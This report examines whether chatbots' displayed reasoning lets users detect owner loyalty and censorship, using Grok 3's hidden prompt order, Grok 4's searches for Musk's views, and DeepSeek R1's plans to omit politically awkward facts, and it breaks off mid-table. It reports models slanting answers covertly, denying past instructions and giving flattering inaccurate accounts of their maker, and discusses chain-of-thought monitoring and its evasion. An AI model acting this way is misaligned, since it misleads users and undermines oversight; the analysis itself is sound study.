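# What users found in chatbots' displayed reasoning: owner loyalty and political censorship in Grok and DeepSeek

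## What displayed reasoning is and how it could work as a check

Since the autumn of 2024, several chatbots have shown users some of the text that the underlying model writes before it answers. This displayed reasoning sometimes includes information that the answer leaves out. In *Grok*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a one-word answer to which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Before it answered "Israel", the display listed a web search for Musk's stance on the conflict and a search of the social network X for Musk's posts about it.

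That exchange and a handful of others in 2025 raised the possibility that displayed reasoning could serve as a consumer check, letting ordinary users without special access find out whose interests a product serves and act on it. Whether it can depends on how the text is produced, how much of it the company shows, and where in the product the favouritism lies.

### How a model comes to reason before it answers

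A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, which is often thousands of tokens long. It then writes an answer that depends on both the question and the chain of thought. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others, to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively.

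*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains the process in more detail. In training an experimental predecessor of R1, the engineers used a template that puts the working between one pair of markers and the answer between another. For each question the model produced 16 responses. Each response earned a reward r, made up in equal parts of a score for a correct answer and a score for the right format. The training program then compared each response with the rest of its group:

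A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training made responses with a high A more likely and those with a low A less likely. The working had to appear between its markers, but its content was not scored. Even so, the working grew longer during training, and the model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

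Much of the interest in reasoning text as evidence arises because training on outcomes alone does not score the reasoning itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, that such training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning may therefore contain things that would be penalized in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

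The public version of R1 fits this description less well. DeepSeek's engineers added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, and late in training they added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score covered only the final text, but the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning. The harmlessness score came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts, with responses marked safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. If those guidelines covered politics, training had already pushed the reasoning that users read towards what DeepSeek considered acceptable.

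### Raw text, summaries and logged actions

R1 showed users its raw reasoning, the full, unedited text that the model writes before its answer. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, could therefore see that this text included plans to avoid "negative comments about the government" in an answer about an earthquake.

Other companies replace the raw reasoning text with a summary, which shortens or rewrites it. Anthropic's developer interface for its recent Claude models omits the thinking text by default and provides a summary on request. A reader who sees only a summary cannot tell whether it has left out a sentence about the company's owner.

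Grok 4's display also contained an action record, a list of the model's actions, such as searches it ran and pages it opened. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that a user could "watch it literally do a search on X".

A logged search is firmer evidence than a model's statement about its motives. Grok's displayed reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The model generated that remark, which may state the reason for the search or may just be a plausible thing to write beside one. The log shows that Grok sent a query, got back 10 web pages and 19 posts, and had them available when it wrote its answer. Anyone can run the same query on X and look at the results. But readers still have to trust xAI to log searches accurately, and they can't tell from the log how much weight Musk's posts carried, since a model can retrieve a source without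 using it.

Displayed reasoning is still useful because it can include relevant information that the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, Young searched the reasoning and the answer text for words connected with the hint. Those words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, only in the answer text in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

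So someone reading the displayed reasoning would have found signs of the hint in most cases where the answer concealed it. But keyword matching misses paraphrases, and words like "pattern" or "source" can appear for unrelated reasons. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to favouritism is that Young's hints were in the question, where the model could quote them, whereas a company's influence on its model may not take the form of words at all.

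### Where favouritism can enter

The easiest place to add an instruction is the system prompt, the text that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it, and The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction never to display it. But the model receives the prompt as text, so parts of it can appear in its displayed reasoning. MacRumors (2025) reported that Grok 3's displayed reasoning repeated an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. A system prompt is also easy to change. Fortune (2025) quoted an xAI cofounder as saying that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone.

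Favouritism can also come from post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text and shapes how it behaves and what it refuses. Post-training gives the model a tendency, but no written instruction that it could repeat in its reasoning. The tendency also remains when the model is run elsewhere. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 avoided questions on Chinese politics even when people ran it privately rather than on DeepSeek's servers.

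A service filter is software separate from the model that blocks or deletes text in a company's app or website. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between browser and server. They found filters on the user's question, web searches and the finished answer. Sometimes the service withdrew an answer after nearly all of it had reached the user's machine. Chinese rules require these services to "uphold the core socialist values", and Ablove and colleagues argue that post-training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a legal duty.

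The model's displayed reasoning is unlikely to reveal such a filter, which acts from outside the model, but users can notice it when an answer is deleted. DW saw DeepSeek write an answer about Taiwan and, seconds later, replace it with an offer to talk about something else. Asia Business Daily relayed a similar account from a user in Mexico.

One way to tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training is to run the model outside the company's service. Fortune (2025) tried this in January with a small version of R1 on a laptop. The small version gave information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had refused to do, but would not say whether Xi had done anything bad. The comparison is only suggestive, because the small version was another company's model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and its training could explain the difference as well as the absence of a filter could.

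In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent R1 prompts on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned blank responses, apparently because of a filter. For another 72, words from the topic appeared in the displayed reasoning but none appeared in the answer. The model itself seems more likely to have left these out, though Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek has not made clear whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer.

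### Loyalty, political censorship and ordinary refusals

Loyalty here means a tendency, intended or not, to favour the interests or views of an owner, company or state over those of the user, without telling the user. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for one form of it by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each response was. The analysis adjusted for how bad each story was and how kind each model was in general, then estimated how much extra favour a company's models gave their own maker. A score of 0 means no extra favour, and 1 means complete favour for the maker and complete disfavour for everyone else.

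Models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek 0.082, Anthropic 0.047 and OpenAI 0.036. Alibaba, Meta and Google models showed no clear effect. Finke and Casper offer three possible causes: the company wanted the bias, the company produced it by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or the model developed it independently. Their experiment does not show which is correct. It does show that a model can have a real loyalty that is too slight for anyone to notice in a single conversation, which is a problem for a check that relies on users reading single conversations.

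In this report, political censorship means withholding or slanting an answer because a state or owner objects to its content, where comparable models answer. Qiu and colleagues begin from the common understanding of censorship as the suppression of objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive content. That definition is too broad here because it would include a refusal to explain how to build a bomb.

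Naseh and colleagues compare R1 with other models to distinguish "global" censorship, which most models share, from "local" censorship, which is peculiar to one model and reflects its maker's policies. When they examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, and many turned out to be requests for something harmful. They therefore built a new set, discarding any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe and keeping the roughly 10,030 that R1 still would not answer properly. R1 typically left its reasoning section empty for these prompts, which *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) calls "thought suppression".

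The test depends on which models are used for comparison. If every American model had the same slant on some question, that slant would count as normal. "Peculiar to one" is also a little too strict, since several Chinese models under the same law may refuse the same question. With those allowances, the test is workable, and a user can apply it roughly by comparing two chatbots.

The episodes below are the main public cases from 2025.

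| Reported in 2025 | Chatbot | What users saw | How they saw it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | DeepSeek R1 | Online version refused a request about Xi Jinping that a small local version answered | Comparison of answers | Fortune |
| 29 January | DeepSeek app | Text about free speech in China disappeared | Deletion on screen | Asia Business Daily |
| 10 February | DeepSeek R1 | Plans to avoid criticism of the government in an answer on the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake | Raw reasoning | China Media Project |
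| 23 February | Grok 3 | An order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Reasoning shown in "Think" mode | The Decoder, MacRumors |
| 11 July | Grok 4 | Searches for Musk's views on Israel and Palestine | Action record | Willison |

### The argument for a consumer check

To get from episodes like these to a check that users can rely on, one has to accept four premises:

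1. A model that favours someone else will usually show it in its reasoning.
2. What the reasoning says is what moved the answer.
3. Users see the reasoning and read it correctly.
4. Exposure leads to correction.

How often premise 1 must hold depends on what the user wants to know. One revealing passage may be enough to expose what a company has done. But a user who concludes that a model has no loyalties because its reasoning shows no sign of them needs the premise to hold nearly all the time.

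Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models' misbehaviour might show in their written reasoning. The first is necessity. In the design behind nearly all current models, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through written text, because the model has no other working memory that could carry it. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A model hardly needs a long chain of steps to leave an awkward fact about an owner out of an answer, so whether loyalty would show depends mostly on propensity, which Korbak and colleagues describe as not generally robust.

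OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some support for using displayed reasoning as a check. It presents the lack of control as reassuring because a model that cannot easily control its reasoning should have difficulty keeping things out of it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent frontier models have become so capable without written reasoning that monitoring it may not remain effective, but also finds that developers can train models to keep their reasoning informative.

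Premise 2 requires faithful reasoning, meaning text that reports the influences that changed the answer. A model can write about its owner and then give the answer it would have given anyway. It can also follow an influence it never mentions, as Young's 11.8% figure suggests.

Premise 3 concerns the reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways in which monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits relevant information, it is hard to understand, or it is clear but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is a problem for premise 1. The other two are problems for premise 3, and untrained users are presumably more exposed to them than researchers. Displayed reasoning can also affect how readers see the chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that stressed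 expertise. Their trust in the chatbot and their sense of its empathy differed across the three versions. The study describes visible thinking as a form of self-presentation, which people do not usually take as a candid admission.

Premise 4 concerns the company. Korbak and colleagues consider making reasoning visible so that users can "observe and report issues", but they decline to recommend for or against it. They worry that a company embarrassed by its model's reasoning will train the model to produce reasoning that looks safe. Complaints would then stop, but the model could still be loyal to its owner, and users would see less evidence of it.

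## Grok: an order repeated and an owner's opinion looked up

Two of the five episodes in the table concern Grok, which gave Elon Musk special treatment in both. In February 2025, users read an instruction that someone at xAI had written. In July 2025, they watched a newer model look up Musk's opinions, though nobody has found an instruction that required it to.

### February 2025: the order in Grok 3's prompt

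xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days its answers had embarrassed the company. Users reported that it put Donald Trump first when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and that it called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. According to The Decoder, xAI dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. So the company was already using the system prompt for quick repairs when the order about Musk appeared in it.

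Users found the order over the weekend of 22 and 23 February. Some had switched on "Think", the setting that displays Grok 3's reasoning, and saw the order there after asking who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. TechCrunch reproduced this once, so the first screenshots are unlikely to be fakes, but one success doesn't show how often the order appeared.

Other users asked Grok for its instructions. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) describes a user on X who asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when finding sources for the question "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" Grok returned a list of rules, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the screenshots that drew the most attention to an X user who posts about AI and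 law under the name Wyatt Walls. In a post that MacRumors reproduced, Walls said the rule about Musk and Trump was in the part of the prompt "that returns search results".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed on 23 February that the order was real. He blamed an employee for adding it without asking anyone. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". Babuschkin also wrote, as Jackson reports, that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

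Nobody outside xAI can check who wrote the line or why. The company's account is plausible, since xAI had patched the death-penalty answers in the same way a few days before. But according to that account, an employee made the change without asking anyone, and reviewers overlooked it. Both can be true only if the line went out as part of a larger change, as The Decoder reported. In that case, a sentence protecting the company's owner by name passed review. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

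It was easier to test whether xAI had removed the order. According to Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, Euronews's fact-checking team, Euroverify, asked Grok the question again, and it answered "Elon Musk". In an archived conversation from while the order was in place, Grok had written that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively, but that Musk was "a notable contender".

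Grok gave both blunt and hedged answers with the order in place and without it, so the order may not explain why those two answers differ. The Swedish trade publication etn.se printed a text that Grok 3 produced at 3:41 a.m. Pacific time on 23 February. The text includes the order in a list of the system prompt's requirements, yet the draft answer just above that list is "Elon Musk." When Fortune tried the same prompts for Nolan's article of 24 February, after the reversal, Grok replied that Musk amplifies disinformation but is "not the top dog". The order concerned sources, and a model can still name Musk based on what it learned in training, or on search results that make the same accusation in other words. Four conversations are far too few to measure an effect, and nobody can now collect more, because users can no longer query Grok 3, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*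 (2026) notes.

### What the reasoning added to a prompt that users could ask for

Babuschkin thought the episode reflected well on xAI. The company kept its prompts open, users had read them and complained, and "the system is working as it should". On this view the displayed reasoning was close to redundant, since anyone could have found the order by asking for it. (Babuschkin told critics that the prompt's instruction never to display it was there only to stop it from slipping into answers by accident.)

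However, a user who had "Think" switched on and asked about misinformation could come across the order in the reasoning without suspecting anything. People ask a chatbot for its instructions when they already suspect a problem. That matters for a consumer check, because most people will never ask to see a system prompt, and those who do will rarely ask in time to catch an order like this one, which seems to have lasted days at most.

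If Walls was right that the order was in the text accompanying search results, a user who asked for the system prompt in a chat where Grok had run no search might have received a copy without it. When the model reasons about a real question, it draws on everything it has received for that question, including parts of the prompt that the user doesn't know exist. This seems to be the best argument that the "Think" display showed users something that a request for the instructions could not.

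The displayed reasoning was less useful as corroboration. Models sometimes invent instructions when users ask for them, so it helped that the same order appeared in both Grok's reasoning and the lists of instructions it printed, in conversations with different people. But all of this came from one model, and a single shared error could have explained it, so the matter wasn't settled until Babuschkin confirmed the order.

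An order's appearance in the reasoning also doesn't show that the model was acting on it. In the text that etn.se printed, Grok went through the system prompt line by line because it had been asked to append every instruction to its answer. The order came up along with a rule about leaving out citations and a note of the date. The order was certainly in the prompt, but the text is no evidence that Grok had discarded any sources. A passage where the model considers a particular article and then drops it because of the order would be much better evidence that it was following the order.

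Asking Grok directly was worse than either method. Jones reports that when Euroverify asked whether it had ever been instructed to ignore sources critical of Musk or Trump, Grok first denied it and then called the episode "a blip". A model doesn't retain a prompt after the company replaces it, so whatever Grok wrote about February's order after the reversal must have come from somewhere else, most likely news coverage it found by searching.

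The absence of an order from the displayed reasoning would have been little evidence that none existed. According to Jackson, Musk had said that xAI would hide some of Grok 3's thoughts so that competitors could not train their own models on them.

### July 2025: searching for Musk's views

Grok 4 came out in July 2025. xAI trained it by reinforcement learning to use tools, including a web browser, and also trained it to find information "from deep within X". The model writes its own search queries, including any for Musk's opinions that appear in its display, though a programmer may have written something that led to such a search.

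On 10 July Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, posted that Grok 4 was focusing almost entirely on finding out what Musk thought. According to the post that ForkLog reproduces, Howard had used "a fresh Grok 4 chat with no custom instructions", which rules out the possibility that his own settings or an earlier message had asked for Musk's opinion. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations Grok provided for a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views, which became the most repeated figure.

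That is 84%, but the figure comes from one conversation and counts documents rather than decisions to search. One search of a prolific poster's account can return many posts, so a model could reach a figure like Howard's after choosing to look at Musk only once or twice.

Willison read about Howard's result the next day, bought a subscription that included Grok 4, and got the same behaviour on the first attempt. The prompt was "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", with a demand for a one-word answer. The display then went through these steps:

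1. Under the heading "Evaluating the request", Grok noted that the question called for one word. It added that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that searching might help because the topic was controversial.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X with the query "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only posts from Musk's account.
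4. With 10 web pages and 19 posts retrieved, it remarked that Musk's stance could provide context. It was looking at Musk's views, it wrote, "to see if they guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

Grok had just written that it had no opinions and that it might search because the topic was controversial. Neither remark is a reason to search for Musk's views in particular. The display offered a justification only after the searches had run, when it mentioned Musk's influence, but it gave no reason for choosing him over the many people who have more influence on that conflict.

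Other runs of the same prompt went differently. Willison reproduces one from the X user @wasted_alpha, in which Grok looked for its own past statements. It searched X for posts about the conflict from Grok's account, found no recent ones, and then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It answered "Palestine", and the displayed steps did not mention Musk.

The wording of the question also seemed to matter. @wasted_alpha had noticed that "who should one" could produce a very different result from "who do you", and Willison tried it. When he asked whom one should support, Grok did not keep to the one-word limit. It ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long answer with a table of pro-Israel arguments, pro-Palestinian arguments and what it presented as the balanced view. Willison mentions no search for Musk among the five. The comparison is informative,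 but it rests on single runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Journalists found the same behavior on other subjects. When TechCrunch asked Grok 4 for its stance on US immigration and on abortion, the displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's views both times, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. The answer on immigration also had a section on Grok's alignment with the views of xAI's founder. Grok did not look up Musk's views for innocuous questions, such as which type of mango is best, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

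eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a test in which the news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok studied the polls, then checked Musk's posts and found that the latest ones did not mention the election. It then inferred what Musk would probably think, and wrote that candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposal to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour "could conflict with Elon's vision". Most of AFP's questions produced no reference to Musk.

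None of these tests measured how often Grok 4 did this, and the screenshots on X overstate it because people share the conversations that surprise them. Still, Howard, Willison, TechCrunch and AFP each looked for the behavior and found it, on at least four subjects, within days of the launch.

### Three explanations for the searches

The system prompt that Grok 4 gave Willison when he asked for it contains no order to consult Musk, although an obvious suspicion in July was that somebody at xAI had again slipped an order into the prompt. Willison posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account name simonw (2025). For controversial questions, it tells Grok to do nearly the opposite and search for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders". Another line encourages "deeper and wider searches" of X for what specific users have posted. That line may help explain why Grok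 4 so readily searched one person's account, but it doesn't name anyone.

One reader commented that the copy could not be complete because it lacked the description of the model's tools, which could easily contain an order about what to search for. Willison had also asked for the search tool's instructions. The copy of these posted by simonw (2025) describes how the model calls the search function and how many results it can request, and Willison found no mention of Musk there either.

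This makes a hidden order unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the copy a model prints of its own prompt can be partial. Willison raised two further doubts the next day. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) relays a report that the most expensive version of Grok 4 refused to show its instructions, although updates to the post suggest that a display fault may have been to blame. The more serious doubt concerns antisemitic replies that Grok had posted on X earlier that week. xAI blamed them partly on a prompt line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but that line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Another part of the same product had therefore been running on unpublished instructions that week.

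The displayed reasoning gives some evidence that Grok 4 had not been instructed to check Musk's opinion. In the run that ended in "Palestine", Grok wrote that "guidelines suggest searching for diverse sources", a fair paraphrase of a line in its prompt. Grok 4's display could therefore mention an instruction it was applying, as Grok 3's had in February. If Grok 4 had been instructed to check Musk's opinion, at least some of the traces would probably mention that instruction. In Willison's trace, Grok cited Musk's influence instead. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not mention every instruction it follows.

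Another explanation is that xAI trained Grok to defer to Musk, on purpose or by accident, by rewarding answers that agreed with him. Grok may then have developed a habit of checking his views without any written instruction to do so. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, leaned towards this explanation in comments to the Associated Press, carried by SFist (2025). He said strange behaviour in earlier versions of Grok had come from changes to the system prompt, "but this one seems baked into the core of Grok". Outsiders had little information to judge by, because xAI had not yet published a system card for Grok 4, the document in which AI companies usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

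Willison preferred a third explanation and thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. The first line of the system prompt states that the model is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, and the model's training data includes the fact that Musk owns xAI. In Willison's explanation, when a user asks for an opinion the model doesn't have, it searches for one that could count as its own, using what Grok has said before and what Musk thinks. He called this "a weird sense of identity".

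The explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Hidden order | Trained deference | Inference from ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that Grok prints | Include the order, unless something withholds it | Include no order | Include no order, but do include the model's name and maker |
| "Who should one support" in place of "who do you support" | Same search for Musk's views | Probably the same search | Much less reason to search for Musk's views |
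| Searches for Grok's own past statements | No reason to expect them | No reason to expect them | Likely in some runs |
| What would stop the searches | Deleting the order | Further training | Removing the model's identity from the prompt, or adding a line against the inference |

Of the three explanations, inference from ownership best fits the evidence from users. Only it explains why Grok would look up its own past statements, and it also accounts for the effect of "who should one", which does not ask for Grok's opinion. The questions that set off searches in the tests by TechCrunch and AFP also asked for Grok's own stance or support. The mango question is a small problem for this explanation because it also invites an opinion. Perhaps Grok 4 treated it as something it could answer without help, but treated political questions as things to research.

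But inference from ownership cannot fully explain the search, because knowing who owns a company is no reason to share the owner's opinions. A newspaper employee who is asked about abortion does not usually look up what the proprietor has said. Something in Grok 4's training must have led it to treat the owner's view as a sensible thing to check, strongly enough that in Willison's run it searched for one man's stance despite a written instruction to cover all sides. Trained deference and inference from ownership are therefore compatible explanations. Training could have made the model ready to search and conform, and the prompt could have supplied the identity.

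Finke and Casper also allow for a mixture of causes, since the three they suggest for models' favouring their makers can overlap. One is that a model develops the bias independently. They point out that nearly all commercial models are told who they are in the system prompt, and might infer from that alone that the company's reputation is worth protecting. Willison's explanation doesn't require this inference, because a model that merely lacks an opinion could end up consulting Musk's account without any goal of protecting him.

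### What xAI admitted and changed

xAI responded in two steps. On 13 July, The Decoder reports, a comment appeared in an updated version of Grok's system prompt. According to the comment, Grok should not automatically base its preferences on subjective questions on what its developers had said in public, Musk in particular. To do so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

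On 15 July xAI published a statement, which Willison (2025) quotes at length, describing two faults in Grok 4. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model would reason that as an AI it had no opinion and, since xAI had made it, would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic "to align itself with the company". When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and answered "MechaHitler", a name from a meme then circulating about Grok.

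Under the new line in the prompt, answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. To deal with the surname, xAI separately told Grok to distrust outside sources and avoid searching the web or X on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. xAI later added that this applied "even when asked".

All of this closely fits the explanation that Grok inferred from its ownership that it should look up Musk's views. The statement of 15 July nearly matches the explanation Willison had published four days earlier, and its mention of past versions of Grok matches the run that ended in "Palestine". In both the surname fault and the searches for Musk, Grok was asked about itself, had no answer of its own, and found somebody else's by searching. Both changes also added text to the prompt, as one would expect if it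 contained no order to delete, whereas the February repair removed a line.

In its comment of 13 July, xAI promised to fix the underlying model, so it presumably believes that part of the cause lies in training and that a line in the prompt will only suppress the problem temporarily. Together, xAI's two statements support the mixed explanation better than they support either part of it alone.

One reason to doubt xAI's explanation is that the company would prefer an account in which nobody had done anything on purpose. But xAI also conceded more than Willison's trace established. In that trace, Grok wrote only that Musk's views might provide context, while xAI said the model was trying to agree with its maker. A company inventing an excuse would probably not have chosen that one. After the antisemitic posts of 8 July, xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments", in which it removed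 parts of the instructions and watched how Grok's behaviour changed. It could then name the lines responsible, in an account that Willison (2025) reproduces. The statement about Musk mentions no such tests. Removing Grok's name and maker from the prompt while keeping the rest would have shown how much of the behaviour depended on identity. Comparing the model before and after its last rounds of training would have shown how much came from that training.

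Finke and Casper later tested Grok 4.3, a successor, by giving it a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions and asking what the reader should do about xAI. Grok advised that no changes were needed, because this was "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. Finke and Casper picked this reply as an unusually favourable one. It is also wrong in a way that flatters xAI, since users had found the problem and published it days before the company said anything.

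### Following an order and deferring without one

The two episodes differ in what a user can find out and in what the company has to do about them, though they may look like the same problem to someone who wants to know whom Grok serves.

February's order was a sentence that someone wrote on a particular day. Strangers could compare its exact wording, and xAI could delete it within hours. Users who had the sentence could ask the company a precise question about it, and they got an answer that named a cause, even if they could not verify it. The sentence was also nearly conclusive evidence that whoever typed it wanted Grok to disregard criticism of Musk and Trump, whether or not anyone senior agreed.

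Nothing comparable existed in July. There was no author to identify, and a user could have read the whole system prompt without learning that Grok 4 would consult Musk's account. The intent was unclear, and there may have been none. The effect on users could still be as large, and arguably larger, because February's order covered a single accusation while the searches covered any political subject on which someone asked for Grok's view. Loyalty need not be intended, so Grok 4's behaviour counts as loyalty wherever the answer concealed it. TechCrunch's question on immigration is a borderline case, because Grok 4 stated there that its answer was in line with the founder's views.

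Deference, unlike a written order, can be seen only through what a model does, and users saw it in Grok 4 because the model happened to search for Musk's opinions. The search wasn't strictly necessary, because Musk's views on Israel, immigration and much else were all over the text on which companies train language models. A model with the same tendency could have given the same one-word answer from what it had already learned. The display would then have shown no searches, and the reasoning might have contained only a few bland remarks about a controversial topic.

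For the same reason, users could check only part of xAI's repair. They could ask Grok 4 the old questions and see whether the searches had stopped, but not whether it still leaned towards Musk when it answered without searching. Under a later Grok prompt, in an undated copy that elifuzz posted, the model must not "search for or rely on" the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok when a question on a contentious political topic asks for a personal opinion and needs no search. The action record would show a banned search, but not whether Grok had relied on Musk's beliefs from memory.

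## DeepSeek: reasoning about what may be said

Some of R1's displayed reasoning showed the model working out how to keep an answer acceptable to the Chinese government, whereas Grok's had shown a written order and a search. Because anyone can download R1, testers could also look for such passages in copies running without DeepSeek's service filters.

### Two plans for an acceptable answer

In January 2025 WIRED asked a copy of R1 for the most important events of the twentieth century, and the model's reasoning included a plan to stress the leadership of the Communist Party. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, adds that R1 also planned to leave out episodes such as the Cultural Revolution and to present the party only in a favourable light. The question wasn't about Chinese politics, and someone who read only the answer would have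 had little reason to notice one missing event, since any such list leaves out a great deal.

The article calls WIRED's copy "locally run", but it also uses that phrase for a copy that TechCrunch tried on Groq, a company that hosts models on its own machines. The phrase therefore seems to mean only that the copy ran outside DeepSeek's service, which is enough to rule out DeepSeek's app as the source of the plan.

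In February, China Media Project asked R1, in Chinese, how many schoolchildren had died in "tofu-dreg schoolhouses" in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. The phrase refers to shoddily built schools that collapsed in towns where older buildings stayed up. Chinese media are allowed to discuss the earthquake, but only in ways the party has approved. That made it a more revealing subject than the Tiananmen massacre, which most people already expect R1 to refuse to discuss.

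The answer gave no number. It described a government that had mobilized quickly and felt "deep sorrow" for the victims, and it referred the user to official channels for statistics. R1's reasoning, however, included official estimates of 5,000 victims and added that international groups thought the toll was much higher. R1 then left the figure out, apparently to comply with a Chinese law against "inaccurate or unsubstantiated" information, and planned to write about the relief effort and avoid words like "protests". The displayed reasoning worked well as a consumer check in this case, because a user who opened it would have found both the missing figure and a reason for its omission.

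The article leaves some doubt about how the trace arose. A caption says that when the testers questioned R1's rationale, it began to consider how to avoid negative comments about the government, but elsewhere the article describes the same considerations as shaping the answer itself. If the caption is right, R1 may have produced these considerations to justify an earlier answer that they had not influenced.

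The article also doesn't give the source of the quoted trace. The testers used DeepSeek's app, servers run by Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), and their own computers, where they ran smaller versions that other developers had modified to be "uncensored". They found the same tactics in all three places. When they asked an uncensored version in English how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese, the answer was 50 to 60 percent, followed by doubts about the surveys. When they asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, the answer gave percentages with no such doubts. So at least part of the slant remained when the model ran outside DeepSeek's servers, even after other developers had tried to remove it.

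R1's answer also depended on the language of the question. In English, it cited Western sources on the earthquake and addressed criticism of the government, so an English speaker who asked the same question might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Some of the reasoning was also much harder to recognize as political. When China Media Project asked in French about stereotypes of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, R1's reasoning included a plan to "present the information neutrally" and to attribute the stereotypes to outside perceptions. One of them was that Urumqi is a place of surveillance, which is well documented. A reader who didn't know that could easily take the plan for ordinary fairness.

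### The legal duty

R1 had some basis for bringing up the law. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Besides the duty to uphold core socialist values, Article 4 prohibits content that incites separatism, undermines social stability or harms "the nation's image". A regulator could probably apply that last phrase to an accurate account of why the schools collapsed. The same article requires companies to make their output more accurate and reliable, but it doesn't limit accuracy to official figures. China Media Project infers that limit from how R1 behaved.

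Article 14 requires a company that finds illegal content to stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. A service filter can remove the content, but further training changes the model itself. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

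The measures don't say how reliably a model must comply. For that, companies had TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee that was current when DeepSeek released R1. It sets three tests of a model's answers:

| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
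|---|---|---|---|
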